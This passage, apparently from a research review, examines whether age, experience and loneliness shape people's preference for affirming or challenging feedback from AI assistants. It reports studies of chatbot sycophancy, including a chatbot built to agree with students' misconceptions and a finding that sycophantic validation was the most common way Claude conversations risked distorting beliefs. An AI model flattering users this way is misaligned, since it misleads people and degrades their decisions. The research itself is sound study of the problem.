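Loneliness is another possible explanation. The French research centre CRÉDOC found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or relational purposes felt lonely always or often, compared with 18% of the rest of the population. It also asked about five complaints, such as insomnia, headaches and depression. Among people with four or five of them, 17% used AI this way, compared with 6% of people with none. These are correlations, so using AI this way could contribute to loneliness as well as result from it.

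Ipsos bva also asked 475 young French people who had taken personal problems to AI to tick their reasons from a list of ten. The most common reasons were that AI is always available (51%), that it is easier than talking to a real person (40%) and that they wanted to have fun (38%). Feeling listened to without judgement was a reason for 36%, while 30% wanted to compare its advice with that of people close to them and 19% said that a therapist costs too much. The list did not include "because it agrees with me". The published results break these reasons down by anxiety and by how often people use AI, but not by age.

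Of these reasons, wanting to avoid judgement is the closest to wanting agreement, and half of the daily users ticked it, compared with a quarter of the occasional ones. But an assistant could tell the man with the candle shop that his plan loses money without suggesting he was foolish to miss it, and he could find it non-judgemental. An affirming response can also be judgemental, for instance if it tells him that his sister doubts him because she is jealous. The young people who ticked this box share a dislike of being looked down on, which concerns tone at least as much as agreement.

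Young people may like agreement more, but their heavier use of chatbots doesn't show that they do. Suppose that 55% of people at every age would pick an affirming assistant, roughly the share in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment. Out of 1,000 Americans under 30, about 200 use chatbots for emotional support, and 110 of those would prefer affirmation. Out of 1,000 aged 65 and over, 20 use them this way, and 11 would prefer affirmation. The younger group would include ten times as many users who favour affirming answers, even though preferences don't differ by age.

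Heavy use isn't a sign of general enthusiasm either. Gottfried and colleagues report that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and over.

In the November 2025 survey, 92% of the young people who had asked for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. McBain and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect flattery rather than good advice, but they did not compare a more agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, so the survey cannot show how much agreement contributed. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly by age, but only 23 of the users were aged 12 to 14. The odds that an 18- to 21-year-old found the advice helpful could have been anything from a tenth of a younger teenager's odds to three times as high.

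### What people ask for in their own words

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the style of answer people want. It analyses 1,500 responses to the PRISM questionnaire, in which English-speaking crowdworkers wrote a few sentences about how an AI should always behave. PRISM is the international survey that Naveed and Fain cited.

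Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, more than twice as often as anything else. Friendliness and support came next at 23%, followed by politeness at 22%. About 5% wanted the AI to be obedient, and 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence them, often because they wanted to make up their own minds.

A few people came close to describing an affirming or a challenging assistant. One wanted the AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways", and others wanted the truth even if "it hurts". But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the responses into about 50 categories of values, none of which was agreement or pushback. Requests for truth don't show whether people wanted to be challenged, because they meant different things by it. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted unpopular opinions, and some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, which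 is a request for a neutral response. Most requests for truth were simply for accurate facts, and an assistant can provide those while still affirming users in other ways, such as by telling a novelist that her first chapter is wonderful.

For the 13 values that were most common, most disputed or most disliked, the researchers used an algorithm to pick out the personal characteristics that seemed to matter, then estimated the size of the differences between groups. Gender, education and region mattered most consistently. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendliness and support, and people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Age was only an occasional predictor, and age differences aren't highlighted in the main discussion.

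This is weak evidence that older and younger people want the same things. The analysis was exploratory, and two people who independently sorted a sample of the responses agreed only moderately, which would blur any real difference. People also wrote down whatever came to mind first. A 70-year-old who takes frankness for granted might not mention it, while a 20-year-old who has just caught a chatbot inventing a fact might write only about that. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that even the differences they found might not reappear if researchers asked about each value directly.

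### Whether people like what they ask for

Naveed and Fain contrasted people's stated wish for truthfulness with the lower ratings of their accuracy-first assistant, but the wishes and the ratings came from different groups of people. Their comparison therefore can't show whether the people who ask for honesty also rate it lower, or whether the two groups just differ in makeup.

The people who wrote about their ideal AI for the PRISM dataset also talked to several models and compared the replies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 of these conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the reply with the most mistakes, though probably not deliberately, since most of the errors were plausible and hard to notice. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

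That last case suggests how people can sincerely ask for the truth and still give a high rating to an assistant that confirms their mistakes. Someone who is sure he is right will take agreement as a sign of accuracy, so he may see no conflict. If this explanation is right, the gap between what people say they want and what they rate highly should be widest on subjects where they feel most certain. None of these studies tested whether that certainty, or the gap, changes with age.

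Since 77% of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, most of them could only guess how they would like one to respond, while most people under 50 could answer from experience. If older people asked for blunter feedback than younger people did in a survey, part of that difference might disappear once they had received it from a chatbot. Surveying only chatbot users would avoid the guesswork, but the older respondents would then be an unusual minority of their generation.

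These problems could easily mislead a developer. Suppose 60% of 70-year-olds and 40% of 25-year-olds say they want an assistant to point out their mistakes, but both groups pick the affirming answer 55% of the time. A developer who relied on the survey would make the assistant blunter for older users, and many of them would like it less. One who relied on the ratings would conclude that age makes no difference, and would miss that more of the older group had asked to have their mistakes pointed out. The choice between the survey and the ratings depends on whether the developer is trying to please people or to respect what they want on reflection, and better data alone won't settle that.

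### A question that would test it

A useful survey question would describe a specific situation and say whether the user is wrong. For example, it could read, "You show an assistant a plan that matters to you. The assistant notices a serious mistake in your costs. Which reply would you rather get?" One reply would praise the plan and leave out the mistake, a second would give arguments for and against such plans without taking a view, and a third would explain the mistake. The replies should sound equally friendly so that respondents don't choose by tone.

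The pollster should also ask about a plan with no mistake in it, because someone who wants approval for a sound plan but correction for a bad one isn't asking for sycophancy. Other versions of the question could cover a quarrel, a piece of writing and a painful feeling. In the PRISM responses, people often wanted different behaviour in different situations, so an answer about a business plan may not apply to a break-up.

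To compare what people say they want with how they rate replies, researchers would ask the same people to return about a week later, describe a plan or conflict of their own, and rate real replies to it without being reminded of their earlier answers. The researchers would need to include people from their teens to their eighties, and record whether each person uses chatbots and what is going on in their life.

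A survey would need around 390 people in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in what two groups say they want, such as 50% against 60%. It would need up to twice as many to detect an equally large age difference in the gap between what people say they want and what they choose. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 adults, so comparing what age groups say they want would take only a few extra questions in an existing poll.

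## How reactions to praise and criticism change from childhood to old age

Psychologists have studied how people of different ages react to praise and criticism, including children and people in their eighties, whom the chatbot experiments largely miss. The findings are mixed on whether older people want more affirmation. Among employees of a Shanghai manufacturer, older workers cared more than younger ones about how favourable their annual review was. In a German laboratory, older adults rated disapproval as less negative than younger adults did, which suggests that they have less to gain from avoiding it.

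People can like feedback, seek it, learn from it and remember it, and each of these reactions may change differently with age. Only liking directly affects training, but the others help show whether the answers people like also do them good.

### Childhood and adolescence

*Want More?* (Zhuang, Feng and Liao, 2017) compared how well 23 children (average age about 9), 23 adolescents (about 13) and 19 young adults (about 20) in China learned from being right and from being wrong. In each round of a card game, a player guessed which of two cards would win, saw whether the guess was right, and then chose between two new cards that followed the same rule. A wrong guess was as informative as a right one, because if one card lost, the other had to be the winner.

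In the plain version of the game, players saw a tick or a cross. In the rewarded version, they saw happy or sad faces, which won or lost them a point towards a prize of sweets. The table shows how often each group got the second choice right.

| | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version, after a right guess | 76.4% | 82.7% | 94.4% |
| Plain version, after a wrong guess | 70.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
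| Rewarded version, after a right guess | 80.8% | 87.9% | 97.4% |
| Rewarded version, after a wrong guess | 78.3% | 76.4% | 93.1% |

All three groups did better after a right guess than after a wrong one. Across both versions, the size of that advantage depended on age (F(2,62) = 4.02, p = 0.02) and was largest among adolescents. In the rewarded version, it was 11.5 percentage points for adolescents, 2.5 for children and 4.2 for adults.

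In the rewarded version, adolescents did about as well as children after a wrong guess, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that teenagers can't learn from criticism. The gap between adolescents' results after right and wrong guesses was wider than children's mainly because adolescents did about 7 points better after a right guess, and that difference was only marginally significant.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that adolescents learn less from negative feedback when a reward is at stake, since the gap differed significantly with age only in the rewarded version. However, when they analyzed both versions together, the age pattern did not differ significantly between them. They also excluded 34 of the 99 people they recruited for nearly always picking the risky card or nearly always picking the safe one. Earlier findings are also mixed. Several studies suggested that children learn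 mainly from positive feedback and adults mainly from negative feedback, but in games where the right choice paid off only some of the time, 9- to 11-year-olds seemed more sensitive to negative feedback.

Teenagers have a reputation for caring a lot about what their peers think of them. This game can't test that, because the feedback came from a computer and concerned a guess about cards. It is also unclear whether teenagers would be as sensitive to a chatbot's opinion, since a chatbot isn't a peer and can't spread gossip. In the Ipsos bva survey, young people found it harder to confide in friends as they got older, but they didn't find it harder to confide in AI, so feelings about peers may be a poor guide to feelings about assistants.

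Research on praise is closer to what an assistant does when it reviews someone's work. In an experiment reported in *That’s not Just Beautiful—That’s Incredibly Beautiful!* (Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, 2014), 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum were asked to copy a painting of roses by Van Gogh. Each child then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful", or did not comment on it. The children then chose which pictures to draw next. The experimenter told them that they might make many mistakes on the hard ones but would learn a lot, and that on the easy ones they would make few mistakes but learn little.

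On average, praise made no difference to how many hard pictures the children chose. But among children with low self-esteem, those who read "incredibly beautiful" chose fewer hard pictures than those who read "beautiful", while among children with high self-esteem they chose more. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that lavish praise sets a standard for next time, which children with high self-esteem see as another chance to do well and children with low self-esteem see as a risk of failing.

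The children, including those with low self-esteem, found the lavish note as sincere as the plain one. A developer who asked them whether they believed the lavish note could not have told from their answers that it was putting some of them off. The researchers did not ask which note the children preferred.

Older children chose more hard pictures overall, but age did not significantly change the effect of praise. The children were at most about four years apart, so this is weak evidence about teenagers or adults. Still, the effect of praise depended on a difference between children of the same age and apparently not on age itself.

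Adults tend to give inflated praise to the children it is most likely to discourage. When 712 adults, mostly parents, wrote comments for imaginary children, 33% of their praise was inflated if the child had low self-esteem and 18% if the child had high self-esteem. Recordings of 114 parents doing maths exercises with their own children showed the same tendency. The Child and Family Blog's *Children’s self-esteem decreases when parents’ praise increases* describes a follow-up in which inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem later, though this correlation does not show that the praise was the cause.

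Something similar could happen when adults rate an assistant's answers to other people. A rater who sees that a nervous beginner wrote the request might pick the most glowing reply out of kindness. Nobody has tested this in the experiments on praise, but such choices would push an assistant towards lavish praise even if beginners didn't particularly like it.

Milder praise can help children with lower self-esteem explore. In *Parental praise and children's exploration*, Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) had about 200 children of the same ages copy lines in virtual reality without seeing what they drew. Halfway through, a parent told them that they had done well, that they had done "incredibly well", or only that they were halfway done. Among children with lower self-esteem, the modest praise led to more varied movements after a failed attempt, which could help them find a better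 movement. The inflated praise did not have this effect. Among children with higher self-esteem, the modest praise reduced variation. All the effects were small.

Children's reactions also depend on what they are praised for. In *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018) praised some 11-year-olds for their ability and others for their effort. After a later failure, the children praised for ability were more likely to blame something other than ability, and they did more to prepare excuses. An assistant can affirm a pupil by telling her that she is a born writer or that she has worked hard on her essay, so an experiment that measures only the amount of affirmation would miss this difference.

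### Working age

*Age Differences in Feedback Reactions* (Wang, Burlacu and colleagues, 2015) provides the most direct evidence that age changes how much people like favourable feedback. The researchers surveyed 623 employees of a machinery manufacturer in Shanghai two weeks before their annual performance reviews and again straight after them. In the second survey, the employees described how favourable the feedback was, how considerately their manager delivered it, and how specific, consistent and relevant it was. They also said how satisfied they were with it and how useful and accurate they found it, and the researchers combined these last answers into one measure of how well the employees received the feedback.

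All three features improved people's reactions to feedback, but how much each mattered varied with age. The table shows roughly how many standard deviations reactions rose when a feature improved by one standard deviation. The figures are calculated from the published coefficients, assuming these are standardised, as their size suggests. The two ages are one standard deviation below and above the average of 35.

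| Improvement in the feedback | Workers aged about 28 | Workers aged about 42 |
|---|---|---|
| More favourable | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| More considerately delivered | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| More specific and relevant | 0.43 | −0.05 |

The exact values are uncertain, but all three age differences were statistically significant. The first row shows the kind of age interaction that would matter for training. It runs opposite to the weak pattern in Cheng and colleagues' imagined quarrels, where affirmation appealed less to older people.

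Older workers also cared more about tact, as the second row shows. A manager can be tactful while pointing out a fault, so this is a reason to doubt that older workers want flattery. If the same held for assistants, an older owner of the candle shop might accept that his plan loses $1,100 a month as long as the assistant put it kindly. A favourable review can also be deserved. Employees' descriptions of how favourable their feedback was had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings in the company's records, so many of those who reported good reviews had received high marks.

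Wang and colleagues also measured what people use feedback for. Older workers were more inclined to use it to learn how others saw them, while younger workers were more inclined to use it to improve their performance and advance their careers. Once the researchers accounted for these two uses, the three age differences almost disappeared. Age explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in each use, so many younger workers also used feedback mainly to learn how others saw them. A developer who wanted to adapt feedback to people would therefore do better to ask what they want it for than how old they are.

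Only about 6% of the sample was aged 50 or over, so the study's comparison of older and younger workers mostly describes people in their twenties, thirties and forties. The results could also reflect when people grew up rather than their age, since the oldest employees grew up during the Cultural Revolution and the youngest during the economic boom that followed. Older and younger employees described the feedback they received as equally favourable and considerate, which suggests that managers were not treating older employees more gently out of China's traditional respect for age.

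Older workers also seek feedback less often. *How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015) combined 69 studies of how often employees seek feedback. Thirteen of these, with 2,292 people, included age. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between age and seeking feedback was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.09).

This difference is reliable but small. If age and feedback-seeking both follow a bell curve, about 46% of the older half of a workforce would seek feedback more than the typical employee does, compared with 54% of the younger half. Feedback-seeking had slightly stronger correlations with time in the job (−0.15) and time in the organisation (−0.19) than with age. Since older employees also tend to have been in their jobs and organisations longer, some of the apparent effect of age may come from being settled in a job.

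Anseel and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. Experienced workers may need less feedback because they are surer of what their job requires, or they may fear looking incompetent if they ask. The second explanation would matter for assistants, because someone who is embarrassed to ask a colleague can ask a chatbot in private.

Neither explanation fits the rest of their results very well. If people sought feedback mainly because they were unsure of their role, those with unclear roles should seek more of it, but the correlation was zero. Fear of embarrassment should discourage people from asking openly but not from quietly watching how others respond to their work, and people who saw more drawbacks to seeking feedback did ask for it less but watched for it just as much. Older workers, however, did less of both. The correlation with age was −0.12 for asking and −0.23 for watching.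 These correlations come from only six and four studies respectively, and their margins of error overlap, but they don't suggest that embarrassment is the main reason older workers seek less feedback.

These studies don't show whether older workers want gentler or blunter feedback. They counted how often people sought feedback on their work, without separating those who wanted compliments from those who wanted to find their mistakes.

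Zacher, Dirkers and colleagues (2017), in *Age-Differential Effects of Job Characteristics on Job Attraction*, asked 82 workers in Germany, aged 19 to 65, to rate the appeal of 40 imaginary jobs that differed in autonomy, variety, importance to other people and feedback. As they predicted, feedback mattered more to younger workers. Each increase in feedback, from little to some or from some to a lot, raised a job's appeal by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale for workers of about 27 and by 0.29 points for those of about 55.

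The prediction therefore held, but it concerned feedback from the work itself, such as a carpenter gets when a door closes properly, rather than praise or criticism from other people. The result suggests that younger workers place more value on knowing how they are doing, which fits the Shanghai finding that they cared more about specific and relevant feedback.

The result for feedback may also reflect a more general difference in how people rated the jobs. Older workers' ratings also depended less on variety and on the job's importance to others, and slightly less on autonomy, though the difference for autonomy was not significant. Zacher and colleagues had expected importance to others to matter more to older workers, but found the reverse. Older people may care less about each of these features, or they may just respond less to short descriptions of imaginary jobs, in which case the result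 for feedback would have little to do with feedback itself.

### Old age

Wang and colleagues based their predictions on socioemotional selectivity theory, which the psychologist Laura Carstensen set out in the early 1990s. According to the theory, people everywhere have a sense of how much of their life is left. When the future seems long, it makes sense to prepare for it by learning skills, meeting useful people and putting up with unpleasant lessons. When little time seems to be left, people have fewer years to benefit from such preparation, so they give more weight to how they feel now and to relationships that are already rewarding.

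These goals influence what people notice and remember. Someone who wants to feel content has a reason to dwell on pleasant things and pass over unpleasant ones. Psychologists call the resulting shift with age the positivity effect. In one study described in *Motivational Influences on Performance Monitoring and Cognitive Control Across the Adult Lifespan* (Ferdinand and Czernochowski, 2018), older adults recalled more positive pictures and fewer negative ones than younger adults.

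According to the theory, people's priorities depend on how much time they think they have left, and age matters only because older people usually think they have less. A seriously ill 30-year-old should therefore have priorities like those of an 80-year-old. The Shanghai study tests this only indirectly, because the researchers did not measure how much time people thought they had. A 42-year-old has about half a lifetime left, but people in China typically retired between 50 and 60, so the end of a career might have felt closer.

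The positivity effect suggests that an older person might take a challenging answer well and then forget the criticism sooner than a younger person would. But remembering pictures is different from remembering a judgment of one's own business plan, and Ferdinand and Czernochowski caution that it is unclear how far the effect extends beyond attention and memory. Wang and colleagues surveyed nearly all the employees in their study a third time, eight weeks after the reviews. People's opinions of the feedback had hardly changed, and the age differences followed the same pattern. There was no sign that older workers' opinions of their reviews improved with time, although the researchers did not test what anyone remembered of the reviews.

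*Effects of positive and negative social feedback on motivation* (Sobczak and Bunzeck, 2023) tested reactions to approval and disapproval more directly. In it, 101 people aged 18 to 35 and 107 aged 50 to 84 pressed a button as fast as they could when a target appeared. Before each attempt, a symbol told them whether a fast response could earn approval, a slow one could bring disapproval, or the feedback would be neutral regardless of speed. In one study, participants saw photos of people with approving or disapproving expressions and gestures. In a second, they saw videos in which the people also spoke.

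Both groups responded faster when approval or disapproval was at stake, and by about the same amount. The researchers calculated that their data were about 24 times more likely if the effect was the same in both age groups than if it differed, which is stronger evidence of similarity than failing to find a difference. This suggests that older people still make an effort to win approval and avoid disapproval, at least on a very simple task.

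The two groups differed more in how they saw the feedback itself. Participants in the video study rated how positive and believable each clip was, from −10 to 10.

| | Aged 18–35 | Aged 50–84 |
|---|---|---|
| How positive: approving videos | 6.54 | 5.78 |
| How positive: neutral videos | −0.43 | 0.17 |
| How positive: disapproving videos | −6.41 | −3.69 |
| How believable: approving videos | 1.94 | 4.94 |
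| How believable: neutral videos | 4.02 | 2.43 |
| How believable: disapproving videos | 2.59 | 3.73 |

Older participants rated disapproval as less negative than younger ones did, by about three quarters of a standard deviation, but they did not rate approval as more positive. The gap between their ratings of approval and disapproval was therefore smaller, at about 9.5 points compared with 13 for the younger group. A tendency among older people to avoid the ends of the scale could explain some of this, but probably not all, because their ratings of approval shifted towards the middle much less than their ratings of disapproval did.

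Older participants found approving videos much more convincing than younger participants did, while the difference for disapproving videos was not significant. If older people are also readier to believe praise from a chatbot, unwarranted affirmation could mislead them more, even if they don't enjoy it more. That is a large extrapolation, though, from videos in which two volunteers in their twenties acted out their reactions to button presses.

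In another experiment, 55 younger and 58 older adults were accepted or rejected in a social interaction. Nikitin, Schoch and Freund (2014), in *The Role of Age and Motivation for the Experience of Social Acceptance*, report that younger adults felt stronger negative emotions when rejected, while older adults were more inclined to avoid unpleasant social situations. An older person could therefore keep away from critics but mind less when she meets one. She might rate a chatbot's challenging answer without resentment and still use a different assistant next time, so a developer would draw different conclusions from her ratings than from her choice of assistant.

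Brain imaging has shown no age difference in responses to praise, but the evidence is thin. In *Neural correlates of positive and negative performance feedback*, Drueke, Weichert and colleagues (2015) scanned 16 men in their twenties and thirties and 16 in their sixties and seventies as they did a quick test of attention. A smiling face signalled that they had done well and a frowning one that they had done badly. Smiling faces produced more activity in brain areas that respond to rewards. Neither this effect nor the effect on how fast the men responded next differed significantly between the age groups. With so few people, however, the researchers could reliably have detected only a difference of at least about one standard deviation between the groups, which would be very large.

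In learning experiments, how approval and disapproval affect older people depends on the task. Ferdinand and Czernochowski describe one study in which older adults made more errors than younger ones when angry faces marked their mistakes, but not when happy faces marked their successes. In another, happy faces reduced older adults' disadvantage in learning a simple rule, whereas angry faces reduced it when the task was more demanding. With points instead of faces, older adults did worse at both levels of difficulty. Gorlick and Maddox (2015), in *Social incentives improve deliberative but not procedural learning in older adults*, found that such incentives help older people with learning that takes conscious reasoning but not with learning that works more like a habit. These results don't show that praise generally teaches older people better than criticism does.

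### Opposite predictions for assistants

One could predict from this research that older people will want more comfort from an assistant. If they care more about feeling good now and less about improving for later, an affirming response offers them more and a challenging one less. In the Shanghai results, favourable and considerate feedback mattered more to the older workers, which fits this prediction.

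One could equally predict that older people will need less approval, because they have had decades to learn what they are good at and that they can survive criticism. If disapproval bothers them less, they gain less when an assistant avoids expressing it. The ratings of disapproving videos and the reactions to rejection fit this prediction, and the decline in feedback-seeking is at least compatible with it.

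Ferdinand and Czernochowski also describe a rival theory of ageing, from the psychologist Paul Baltes and colleagues, in which preventing losses becomes more important to people than making gains as they get older. This implies that how much older people welcome criticism from an assistant depends on the subject. At 66, the man with the candle shop has fewer working years left to earn back his savings than he would have had at 27, so he might be especially glad of a warning about the rent. That reason doesn't apply to criticism of a poem he wrote for his granddaughter.

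The predictions about comfort and approval are hard to tell apart in an experiment that compares only affirming and challenging answers. The difference between those answers is the sum of the step from challenging to neutral and the step from neutral to affirming. A greater wish for comfort should mainly enlarge the second step, while less sensitivity to criticism should shrink the first. If both happen as people age, they could cancel out, as in these invented figures.

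| Rise in rating | Aged 25 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| From challenging to neutral | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| From neutral to affirming | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| From challenging to affirming | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A developer who looked only at the bottom row would miss an important difference between the age groups. Replacing an affirming answer with a neutral one would lower the 25-year-olds' ratings by 0.3 points and the 70-year-olds' by 0.7. Replacing a challenging answer with a neutral one would raise both groups' ratings, but the 25-year-olds' would rise more.

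The German video ratings allow a rough check because they include neutral clips. From disapproving to neutral clips, ratings rose by about 6 points in the younger group and 3.9 in the older one. From neutral to approving clips, they rose by 7 and 5.6 points. The smaller increases among older people support the idea that they need less approval, but not the idea that they want more comfort. However, taken individually, only the age difference in ratings of disapproving clips was significant, and participants were judging how positive a clip was rather than which one they would like to receive.

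### From managers and experimenters to chatbots

A manager's review is an imperfect model for an assistant's answer because it can affect pay, promotion and a relationship that may last for years. A worker who cares how favourable the review is may be thinking of these consequences rather than the compliment. If the older employees in Shanghai wanted good reviews because they would find it harder to get another job, their preference might disappear when they asked a chatbot about a birthday speech, since the answer wouldn't affect their employment. If they wanted to know how other people saw them, a chatbot could tell them little about that.

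Almost nothing depends on the feedback people receive in laboratory studies. A frowning face after a slow button press has no bearing on a person's marriage or career, and it comes without reasons to weigh. Most of these studies also measured speed or accuracy, which raters' choices do not record. A person might respond as fast to avoid a frown at 75 as at 25, yet feel very differently at the two ages about an assistant that sided with his sister.

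People can also respond to a chatbot in ways they can't respond to a review or an experimenter. If they dislike a challenging answer, they can privately argue with it, reword the question to get a kinder one, or try a different assistant. Older workers may be less inclined to seek feedback from colleagues, but this may not extend to a chatbot, which they can consult at any hour without embarrassment.

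The workplace findings are therefore most likely to apply when people ask an assistant to judge their work, such as a report, a job application or a set of accounts. Like a workplace review, the assistant's answer can be favourable or unfavourable, tactful or blunt, and specific or vague, and a researcher could test each of these features separately with people of different ages. The findings are less likely to apply to conversations about quarrels and feelings, where people in the chatbot experiments valued affirmation mainly as emotional support.

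## Life circumstances that may matter more than age

A 27-year-old and a 66-year-old who are both opening their first shop may want more similar feedback than two 66-year-olds, one opening his first shop and the other a lifelong shopkeeper. Experiments suggest that people become more interested in hearing about their mistakes as they gain experience, or just feel more experienced. There is less evidence on whether distress or loneliness makes people favour affirmation, and some of it suggests the opposite. The subject of a conversation may also matter. Young and old people bring different subjects to assistants, so their ratings could differ even if age itself had no effect.

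### Experience with the task

In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong* (2012), Finkelstein and Fishbach asked 87 American undergraduates in French classes how much they would like to learn from two kinds of teacher. One mostly pointed out what students did well, and the other mostly their mistakes and how to fix them. The table shows the students' average interest on a seven-point scale.

| | Teacher who points out strengths | Teacher who points out mistakes |
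|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Advanced students | 4.25 | 5.45 |

Beginning French students were equally interested in both teachers, while advanced students clearly preferred the one who corrected them. Age is unlikely to explain this, because all the students were undergraduates. But the advanced students had studied French for more than six years on average, and people who dislike correction may have quit long before that.

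To deal with this problem, Finkelstein and Fishbach made some people feel more experienced than others. They asked 73 women how often they had manicures or painted their nails. For some, the answer options ranged from "less than twice a month" to "once a week", so most women chose options near the bottom and felt like novices. For the others, the highest option was "more than once every 2 years", which made the same habits look frequent. Each woman then described how she looked after her nails and chose whether a beauty consultant would tell her what she did well or what she could improve. All the women made to feel like experts chose to hear what they could improve, compared with 74% of the others, even though the two groups did their nails about equally often.

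Even a few minutes of practice may make people more likely to choose advice over praise. In another experiment, 26 students who knew no German copied German texts for six rounds of 30 seconds, and after each round they chose between praise and advice on how to improve. The share who chose advice rose unevenly from 50% after the first round to 82% after the last, which was too quick a change for aging to explain.

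Finkelstein and Fishbach also tested how feedback affected 81 students, some of whom were active in environmental groups and counted as experts. At first, 92% of the experts and 74% of the others chose to hear which of their habits were ineffective. Two weeks later, the researchers randomly praised or criticised each student's recycling and asked how much of a possible $25 prize the student would give to Greenpeace.

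| Average pledge | After praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Active in environmental groups | $2.92 | $8.53 |
| Not active | $8.31 | $1.24 |

The researchers suggest that novices use feedback to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing, so praise encourages them. Experts, they suggest, have already decided and use feedback to judge how much they have left to do, so criticism motivates them. A longer version of the typing task gave this some support. When feedback came after the first of 15 rounds, people typed more words after praise than after criticism, and the reverse was true when it came just before the last round. But the people given feedback before the last round, who stood in for experts, were also nearly finished, and they typed fewer words than the novices did, perhaps because they were tired.

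None of this shows that beginners want sycophancy. They chose between hearing about strengths and hearing about faults, and in most of these experiments the majority chose faults. They also chose before reading any feedback, whereas a rater chooses after reading both answers, when the criticism may sting.

If experience makes people readier to hear criticism, older people should be readier too, at least in work they have done for decades. But among the Shanghai employees, older workers cared more about a favourable review, so experience can't be the whole explanation there. Experience is also specific to a task. If the man with the candle shop is a retired designer, he might want to hear every flaw in his labels but hope for encouragement about running a shop, and an assistant could infer little about either preference from his age.

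Experience may also affect what people remember. *Does receiving positive or negative feedback change our memories about a decision* (Allegretta, Ciminaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 managers, aged 41 on average, with 75 university students, aged 21 on average. Each person imagined a first day at a new company and made ten small decisions. Whatever they chose, five decisions brought approval and five disapproval. When later asked which options they had picked, the managers were more accurate about the decisions that had brought approval, while the students remembered those that had brought disapproval better than the managers did. This interaction between feedback and seniority was small but statistically significant (p = 0.034).

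Allegretta and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to professional experience, and report that age had no significant effect when they added it to the analysis. But age and experience are very hard to separate in this sample. The published averages imply that whether someone was a manager or a student accounts for about 64% of the variation in age. The result also fits the positivity effect, which psychologists usually link to ageing. The study tested memory for decisions, so it can't show which feedback either group liked.

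Beginners may also reward unwarranted agreement because they can't recognise it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates tried to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. They worked on one with a chatbot instructed to go along with their misconceptions, and on the other with a chatbot that usually corrected them. The students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, which was not significantly different from no improvement.

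Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable, and some blamed their own questions for its poor advice. One student rejected a chatbot's valid correction and then rated that chatbot as unreliable. With only 24 students, the study could have missed moderate differences in these ratings. The students did rate the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and for how much they thought their program had improved, so developers might learn more by asking users about results than about helpfulness.

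All the students were between 20 and 23 and none were experts, so the study can't show how age or expertise changes ratings. It suggests that experts might rate an agreeable answer lower because they see the mistake in it, even if they enjoy criticism no more than anyone else. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at MIT that may help. It varies flattery and factual agreement separately, and tests whether the best level depends on the user's confidence and expertise.

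### Distress and isolation

Finkelstein and Fishbach predicted that people in a bad mood would seek praise to cheer themselves up, regardless of their expertise, but did not test this. Some users describe something similar. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's views on asking chatbots about health and relationships, those who valued an agreeable chatbot often had few people to support them. One participant found searching for affirming material about being a trans man slow and disheartening, and sometimes met transphobia, even within the LGBTQ community. Other participants disliked the agreement, and one complained that chatbots act like a "yes man".

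Users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) were similarly divided about ChatGPT. Some found its validation therapeutic, while others worried that constant validation could deepen isolation by making people feel justified in cutting others off. These comments show why someone might want affirmation, but not whether isolated people want it more often than other people.

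*Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 people aged either 18 to 24 or 48 to 54. Lonelier people were more likely to find chatbots easier to interact with than humans, and so were people with more attachment anxiety, which is a fear of being rejected or abandoned by those close to them. The younger group scored higher on both, so a researcher who didn't measure loneliness could mistake its effect for an effect of age. Age may also change how much loneliness matters. Loneliness predicted finding chatbots easier only in the younger group, although the difference between the groups was marginally significant.

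But a lonely person who finds a chatbot easier than a human may simply like a patient listener, and might be just as happy with one that disagrees. In the most direct test, Ibrahim and colleagues report that affirmation did not have stronger effects on people with weaker social ties. This is stronger evidence on this point than the survey because the researchers varied affirmation itself, though they could have missed a modest difference.

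People who choose to confide in an AI also rate it differently from people who don't. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Since most ordinary users have chosen to talk to an assistant, their ratings probably overstate how much other people would like the same answers.

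For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from December 2025. They flagged those in which Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. They also rated how vulnerable the user seemed, based on signs such as isolation, bereavement and mental health crises. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the researchers flagged the conversation. Sycophantic validation was the most common way in which Claude might have distorted beliefs.

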